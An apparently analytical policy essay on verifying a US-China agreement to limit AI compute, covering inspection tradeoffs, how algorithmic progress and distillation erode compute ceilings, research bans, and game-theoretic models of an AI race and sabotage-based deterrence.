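| Security features in chips | Which software and model a chip loaded | A signed statement | Only on some recent chips |

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring an arms agreement has to show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it endangers the country being monitored. Often no arrangement does both, and they consider this the main reason countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In an example from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a country has to reveal where its bases are to prove that it has not deployed a weapon there, and an enemy can later bomb them.

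A single AI data center may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a monitor checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for national security work and how a leading company organizes its research. Even a series of reports on chip use alone could reveal the timing of a company's experiments.

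The United States probably has more to lose from leaks, because its companies are ahead. A whole model is fairly easy to protect. At one bit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to leak. But a good research idea may fit into a 1,000-word note, which would leak in about 13 hours. Chinese equipment inside an American data center would therefore need extremely tight controls. Cankaya accepts this and warns that leaking even a few bits from the isolated computers could matter.

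Daley fears a cycle in which a government that is afraid of spying restricts what inspectors see, the other government becomes less sure of compliance and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI could make this worse, since it would help analysts draw secrets from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier. The best protection Daley can suggest is a system that lets the inspected country check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but nobody has shown that such a system would work against a hostile government.

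### How good the checks have to be

Arms control agreements have never required certainty that violations would be detected. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, the United States would have to detect a violation of an AI agreement and act on it within the breakout time.

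Imperfect checks can meet that standard. Suppose inspectors at a declared site have only a 10 percent chance each week of noticing a forbidden training run. Over a run of 100 days, or about 14 weeks, their chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77 percent. In the earlier example with invented numbers, that would be just enough to deter a government that put the risk of losing control at 10 percent. Even if Washington found out only at the end of the run, it would have about five months left of an eight-month lead.

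Once a model is finished, people can copy it. Daley writes that a system which detects the training run only then "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would therefore do better to sample a run while it is going on than to audit it afterward.

How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientist. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests legal. A hawk who demands certainty about AI can reject any inspection system, because someone can always imagine a way around it. But advocates can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real weaknesses as excuses. That would be easy while nobody has tried to defeat a complete system.

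### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect the diversion of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within a month if the plutonium is in a form a country could quickly use. Negotiators on AI would have to choose comparable figures for computing power and keep revising them as models and chips improved.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same. The INF Treaty banned one Soviet missile and allowed another whose first stage looked much the same from the outside. American inspectors X-rayed missiles as they left the factory to look for the difference without taking them apart, and the taps and reruns have the same purpose.

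Data centers are harder to inspect than missiles because they can switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one between two visits. Inspectors would have to watch continuously or keep records that nobody could alter. Their equipment would also have to be far more complicated than a nuclear inspector's seals and radiation detectors. Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival governments could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

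Inspections can also stop. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to such a break, because a few months without inspectors could be long enough for a large training run. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that Washington would not have to prove what was happening at sites it couldn't inspect.

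One nuclear precedent would be fairly easy to copy. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking a treaty that neither country had ratified. The United States and China could do something similar with a small cluster that held no secrets, and let engineers from each country try to cheat the other's equipment. Daley recommends such joint tests before either government settles on a negotiating position. Washington would learn whether the taps and reruns worked on Huawei's chips, without promising to limit anything.

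## Whether better algorithms would defeat compute limits

Models could become more dangerous even if inspections worked perfectly and nobody exceeded the compute limit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A model that would exceed the limit today might fit under it in a few years. Hawks can argue that the United States would be giving up its lead for a limit that becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's much stricter limits, see the same problem, so their draft restricts research as well as compute.

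### How long a ceiling would last

Suppose a dangerous capability takes R times the permitted compute today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor g each year. After t years it needs R/gᵗ times the permitted amount. It fits under the ceiling once that figure reaches 1, which happens when

t = log R / log g

If R is 100 and g is 3, that takes about 4.2 years. Making a ceiling ten times lower adds only 2.1 years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

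The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's main result, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which works out to a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year. But the study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

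Studies that include some of the later training mostly find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability, identifies those that reached the same level with less compute, and fits a line through them. Its main estimate is sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits similar lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages them. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

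| g | Source | Years until a capability with R = 100 fits | Years after July 2025 until Grok 4's level fits under MIRI's ceiling (R = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 study | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, highest average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last column is probably too generous, since GPT-5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with far less compute. But such estimates are fragile, because with so few models to compare, one inefficient model can distort a whole trend. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out a month apart, and Epoch AI calculates that if GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, the implied annual rate would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, which is implausible.

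The price of using a finished model often falls faster than the number of operations needed to train an equally capable one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Putting 13 into the formula would wrongly give 1.8 years instead of 4.2, because prices also fall as chips get cheaper and companies compete for customers, and neither reduces the number of operations needed for training.

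*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate efficiency gains by looking only at open models and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of around threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Such gains would still matter once somebody had a dangerous model, because its owner could run more copies on the same chips.

### Where the savings come from

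The formula assumes that g doesn't depend on the size of training runs. If efficiency gains depend on ever larger runs, a ceiling would slow those gains and stay effective longer than the table shows.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most innovations individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network developers used before Transformers. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement.

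Unlike the smaller changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute as scale grew. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2023, the researchers estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small models, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

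Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This helps the case for a ceiling, but less than it seems to, because their 2023 figure is for training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and MIRI's ceiling would allow runs 77 times as large. Developers would keep every gain already made at that scale and lose only those that appear at larger scales. The experiments were also tiny, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions extrapolate from them across five orders of magnitude.

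Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gain from replacing the design of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with that of the recent OLMo-2 to the gain from replacing 2019 web text with carefully filtered 2025 text. They write that a naive reading of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If so, a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the work that improves models, because choosing better text looks like ordinary office work.

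Companies also differ in how efficiently they use compute. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), some developers need up to 61 times as much as others to reach the same capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that difference equals 3.7 years of general progress. Even inspectors who knew exactly how much compute a Chinese company had used would therefore know rather little about what its model could do.

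### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the hawks' most obvious example. In January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests only months after o1 appeared. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training o1 took about ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built under hardware constraints, as evidence that even the strictest chip controls would not stop progress.

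Training R1 took only four times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling would allow. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), developers could have matched R1 under the ceiling by about April 2026. MIRI's researchers accept that models trained at their ceiling would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect.

But DeepSeek was repeating something OpenAI had already done, which is easier than doing it first. Once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, several other companies followed within months. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute at the frontier, partly because the richer companies also have talented researchers and can copy their rivals' published methods. DeepSeek's later record fits this view, since CAISI placed its V4 Pro about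 eight months behind the frontier. The example is therefore good evidence that a compute ceiling would lose its effect over time, but it does little to show that a company staying under the ceiling could overtake one that exceeded it.

### How much distillation explains

Part of the saving may come from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI reports that a smaller model distilled from R1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94 percent on a set of math problems, against R1's 97. On a harder math test, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 percent, against R1's 80. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several times over, but probably not tenfold.

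Distilling a model doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In November, an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one cause among several. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's model and credits the company's work on data, algorithms and training methods.

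The measured savings fit the middle view best. A several-fold saving is too large to dismiss, but it isn't enough to explain how companies with perhaps a tenth of the compute stay within months of the frontier. American companies can count suspicious requests to their models, but they can't tell from that count how good the Chinese models would have been without the answers.

Advocates can reply that limits would leave less to distill, because American companies would stop producing better models to copy. Suppose, hypothetically, that distillation supplies a factor of 2 in a tenfold yearly gain. Without it, g would be 5, and a capability that needs 100 times the permitted compute would come within the limit after 2.9 years instead of two. This modest benefit would apply only to capabilities beyond those of existing models, because MIRI's draft lets people keep using today's models, so developers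 could keep distilling them. The benefit would be even smaller if distillation contributed as little to Kimi K3 as the model's defenders believe.

### Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

Governments could respond by cutting the permitted compute each year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years if g is 3, and to 10²¹ if g is 10.

Cheating would become harder to find as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 after 6.3 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or after three years if they became ten times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues'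 draft agreement exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. After two years of threefold annual progress, governments would have to lower that limit to about two chips to keep the same margin of safety. After two years of tenfold progress, they would have to monitor even single chips less powerful than an H100, including some in consumers' computers.

Beijing would also have to accept each cut to the ceiling. A Chinese company could plan a project that was legal under one ceiling and find it forbidden a year later, and Chinese officials who already suspect a plot to hold their country back would have a new grievance. Lowering the ceiling could probably work for a few years, which may be enough for someone who wants time to study current models. It can't sustain the halt of several decades that MIRI has in mind.

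### Experiments need compute too

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so advocates of compute limits sometimes hope that a shortage would slow the discovery of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of MIRI checked this by estimating the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models. Barnett based each estimate on the paper that introduced the innovation.

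The result is discouraging for advocates. Half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no operations. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the monitoring threshold for training runs in MIRI's draft.

These figures understate how much compute these innovations need, because papers rarely report failed experiments and other researchers often do the large-scale testing later. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and MIRI's ceiling would start to restrict this research. But researchers short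 of compute would look for ideas that take little compute to test, which are also the ideas most useful to someone building a model under a ceiling.

Barnett adds that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, for the same reason. That is a problem for McGuire, whose plan to widen the American lead depends on those controls. If Chinese researchers can find better methods despite a shortage of chips, both maximum pressure and a treaty would be less effective.

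### Checking a ban on research

The remaining option is to restrict the research itself. In MIRI's draft, an international body would classify research as controlled or banned if it makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, or if it develops methods of spreading training over small sites. Even a partly successful ban would help. If it cut yearly algorithmic progress from tenfold to about threefold, any compute ceiling would last twice as long.

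Frontier model researchers are few enough to watch. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement listed 470 contributors, and DeepSeek's V3 paper listed 199 authors. Scher and colleagues put the total at leading companies at around 5,000. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track their jobs, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. A country that wanted a secret program would struggle to recruit many well-known researchers without anyone noticing their absence.

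The draft's interview and inspection rules favor a government with something to hide. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews, so a Chinese scientist might have to answer American questions in front of a Chinese official. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year, with access within 24 hours, but each needs the consensus of the Executive Council. China would be one of the council's two founding members, so it could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The United States would learn something from the refusal, but not what was in the laboratory.

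The United States would have a different problem, because an American researcher forbidden to publish an algorithm could go to court, which a Chinese researcher realistically could not do. The US government has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but when it tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

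Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a forbidden method in use than in development. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar one in a declared run would be evidence of banned research. But a government could develop methods in secret and save them until it was ready to break the agreement, which would shorten its breakout time.

### When AI does the research

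All this assumes that people do the research. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, and that the research group METR projects AI will do more than 99 percent of research tasks by 2032. IFP also describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar time. As of August 2026, however, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in overall capability.

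If automation does speed up algorithmic progress, g would rise. If g started at 3 and doubled every year, a capability 100 times over the ceiling would fit under it after 2.7 years, instead of the 4.2 years it would take if g stayed at 3. Epoch AI considers a runaway acceleration possible but thinks a compute shortage would probably hold it back.

Interviews and employment records would reveal little about research done by AI systems. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that restrictions aimed at human researchers would become far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor how people use finished models. At a declared site, inspectors could require the chips to run only approved models that can't do AI research, or they could use the network taps and reruns described earlier to sample what the models were working on. An AI system needs chips the whole time it does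 research, while a person can work with a notebook, so the AI system's work might even be easier to observe at large declared sites.

Someone would still have to judge whether a sampled task was forbidden, and a model that speeds up a bank's software does much the same work as one that speeds up the training of its successor. Companies would also have to reveal the content of their work, because neither a hash nor a confirmation that the right model ran would show whether the task was forbidden.

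Small sites are a harder problem. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster that size has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models, which take up about one terabyte. Someone could therefore run one of these models on an unmonitored cluster and have it work on better algorithms. Deleting the models wouldn't reassure anyone, since nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

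Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance AI research. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code. Barnett recommends stopping before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. If the companies' own forecast is right, governments have until about 2028 to do this.

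## Which mistake would cost more

A hawk and a safety advocate could agree about how well China keeps its promises, how many chips it could hide and how soon inspectors would notice a violation, and still disagree about signing an agreement. This is because they fear different mistakes. Hawks mostly fear that Washington will sign and China will cheat and then overtake the United States. Safety advocates mostly fear that Washington will refuse, keep racing and lose control of the AI it builds.

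People on both sides think the mistake they fear would be permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, noting that governments take strict precautions against far less likely and less harmful disasters, such as those in the nuclear industry.

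### A simple model

A short formula can compare the two mistakes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agreement is worth making if

cut in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe > chance of undetected cheating × loss from undetected cheating

Suppose an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 percent, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. The agreement's expected benefit is then 0.04 × 100, or 4. Suppose also that China has a 50 percent chance of cheating and that Washington would detect 60 percent of cheating in time. The chance of undetected cheating is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. The agreement is worth making if the loss from undetected cheating would be less than 4 / 0.2, or 20, which is a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe.

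| Cut in risk | Chance of cheating | Chance of detection in time | Break-even loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50% | 60% | 20 |
| 1 point | 50% | 60% | 5 |
| 4 points | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| 4 points | 90% | 20% | 5.6 |
| 15 points | 90% | 20% | 21 |

Two people can accept every probability in the first row and still disagree about whether to sign. Someone who puts the loss from undetected cheating at 10 expects to gain 4 and lose 2, and would sign. Someone who puts it at 40 expects to gain 4 and lose 8, and would refuse. Better intelligence about China's data centers could not settle the disagreement, which is about how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with a loss of control.

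Hawks and advocates also dispute the probabilities. Advocates who think a race would probably end in disaster expect an agreement to reduce the risk greatly, so they could sign even with a partner that is likely to cheat, as the last row shows. Many hawks expect little or no reduction, because they regard the American lead as a protection that limits would give away. Dodge and Hochberg treat Chinese cheating as nearly certain, while advocates answer that its likelihood depends on the inspections.

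The loss from cheating depends on how much a short lead matters. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the main task for America and its allies was to avoid squandering their advantage. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States could recover from eight months of secret Chinese progress.

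### What the model leaves out

If China raced in secret, the agreement also might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If undetected cheating eliminated the whole cut in risk, the expected benefit would fall from 4 to 3.2, and the break-even loss from 20 to 16. If a hurried secret project instead raised the risk to 12 percent, the break-even loss would be 14.

A second omitted point favors the advocates. The United States could lose a race even if it signed nothing, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Suppose China would win an open race 25 percent of the time, would always win if it cheated undetected, and would never win if it complied. If Washington detected cheating, the two countries would return to an open race. With the probabilities in the first row, an agreement would raise China's chance of winning only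 from 25 to 27.5 percent. But if China would win an open race just 5 percent of the time, an agreement would raise its chance to 21.5 percent. Hawks who are confident of winning therefore have much more reason to refuse an agreement than hawks who think the race is close.

The formula also leaves out the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes war more likely, because each government may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. But an agreement has drawbacks even if everyone complies. New medicines might arrive later, and a shared limit could let China catch up without violating the agreement.

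Finally, the model leaves out how much good detection would deter cheating. In the table, raising the chance of detection from 60 to 80 percent doubles the break-even loss, but the real effect would probably be larger.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

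The earlier example of two governments deciding whether to race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on p, the chance of losing control. Winning is worth 100, finishing level 70 and a loss of control 0, so racing against a restrained rival is worth 100(1 − p). That is more than 70 when p is below 30 percent, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above 30 percent, it is a stag hunt.

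*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a general version of this result. Measured from mutual restraint, let W be the gain from winning safely and D the loss from a catastrophe. The game changes at

p = W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

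The loss from being beaten does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing to China cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse loss does raise the level of assurance a government needs. In the earlier example, with a 40 percent risk of losing control, a government should hold back only if it is at least 64 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing the race were worth 10 instead of 40, it would need to be 73 percent sure. Hawks can therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt and still refuse to hold back first.

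Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show that the answer also depends on how much racing helps. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that holds back while its rival races still has a chance x of being first, and if either country races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

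(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A − B is 100. If a cautious country keeps a 20 percent chance of being first, the temptation to race is 30. If it keeps a 40 percent chance, the temptation is only 10, so a much smaller shared danger is enough to make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same dangers. If Washington put the risk of losing control of AI at 40 percent and Beijing put it at 10, Washington would prefer to cooperate as long as Beijing did too (a stag hunt), but Beijing would gain by defecting whatever Washington did (a prisoner's dilemma). Reassuring Beijing about American intentions would therefore not be enough.

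### Spending a lead on caution

The United States could avoid relying on China by getting further ahead, perhaps through McGuire's maximum pressure, and then slowing down. If China keeps advancing at the old American pace and American developers slow to a fraction s of that pace, a lead of M months lasts M / (1 − s) months. An eight-month lead lasts 16 months at half speed. American developers make eight months of progress in that time, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. The gain is always M months, whatever pace they slow to. A lead of 18 to 24 months would cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, and using all of it would leave the two countries level.

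A leader might pause out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies facing a danger that grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high enough, the leader advances to a certain point and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

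But the follower may not stop when it catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, the technology is moderately uncertain, and the leader would win 70 percent of the time if both countries raced or both paused. By the paper's formulas, the leader pauses whatever the follower does if a catastrophe is at least 0.9 times as bad as winning is good. The follower keeps racing unless a catastrophe is at least about 1.5 times as bad.

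Between those values, the pause reduces the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 52 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 7 percent. A hawk would hardly accept an almost even chance of losing to China in exchange for that lower risk, and safety advocates would still face a risk that Scher and colleagues would find intolerable.

### Reciprocal steps

If each country renewed a short pause only when the other complied, neither would have to trust the other for long. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues show that the threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint even where a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma.

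If the temptation to race is worth 30 and the shared loss is 10, ignoring any profits along the way, both countries race when they decide only once. If they instead decide repeatedly and detect cheating after one round, a country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives in that round, and otherwise faces an open race. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below a third.

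This makes slow detection dangerous. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month. If a government notices cheating after two months, the chance that AGI arrives first is about 10 percent, and the threat easily deters cheating. If detection takes eight months, the chance is 34 percent and the threat fails to deter. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, since a country that expects to win within weeks has little reason to fear what its rival will do next year. Reciprocal steps would therefore work best early, when models are less dangerous, and could collapse when restraint mattered most.

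Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem when companies can hide their latest models for a while. A longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival responds. That is a reason to inspect models that companies use only internally, as well as those they release.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats. If any country made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each country would expect this and hold back. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

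*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate, from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centers or chip supplies. It cites the sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten in return, and North Korea built its weapons despite the sabotage, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond.

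Nuclear deterrence also has an advantage that MAIM lacks. A country can wait for a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but it might have no way to respond to a rival that had secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it, so sabotage has to come before that point. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that this requires a stage of AI progress that outsiders can both observe and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem. A government that couldn't find a secret data center in time to enforce an agreement couldn't find it in time to sabotage it either, so MAIM still requires good detection, even though it doesn't require China's permission to inspect.

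The threat would apply to American projects too. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, maximum pressure could provoke Chinese sabotage before it produced an agreement. The essay answers critics who call MAIM unstable by arguing that building superintelligence would create dangerous tensions whether or not governments adopted MAIM.

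That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the threat safe to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising way to slow both countries down, but warns that better cyber defenses could leave missiles as the only means of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over computing that looked harmless. But they say a government might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. If the threat of sabotage cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and a nuclear war were half as bad as that catastrophe, the threat would be worth making only if it raised the chance of war by less than 8 percentage points.
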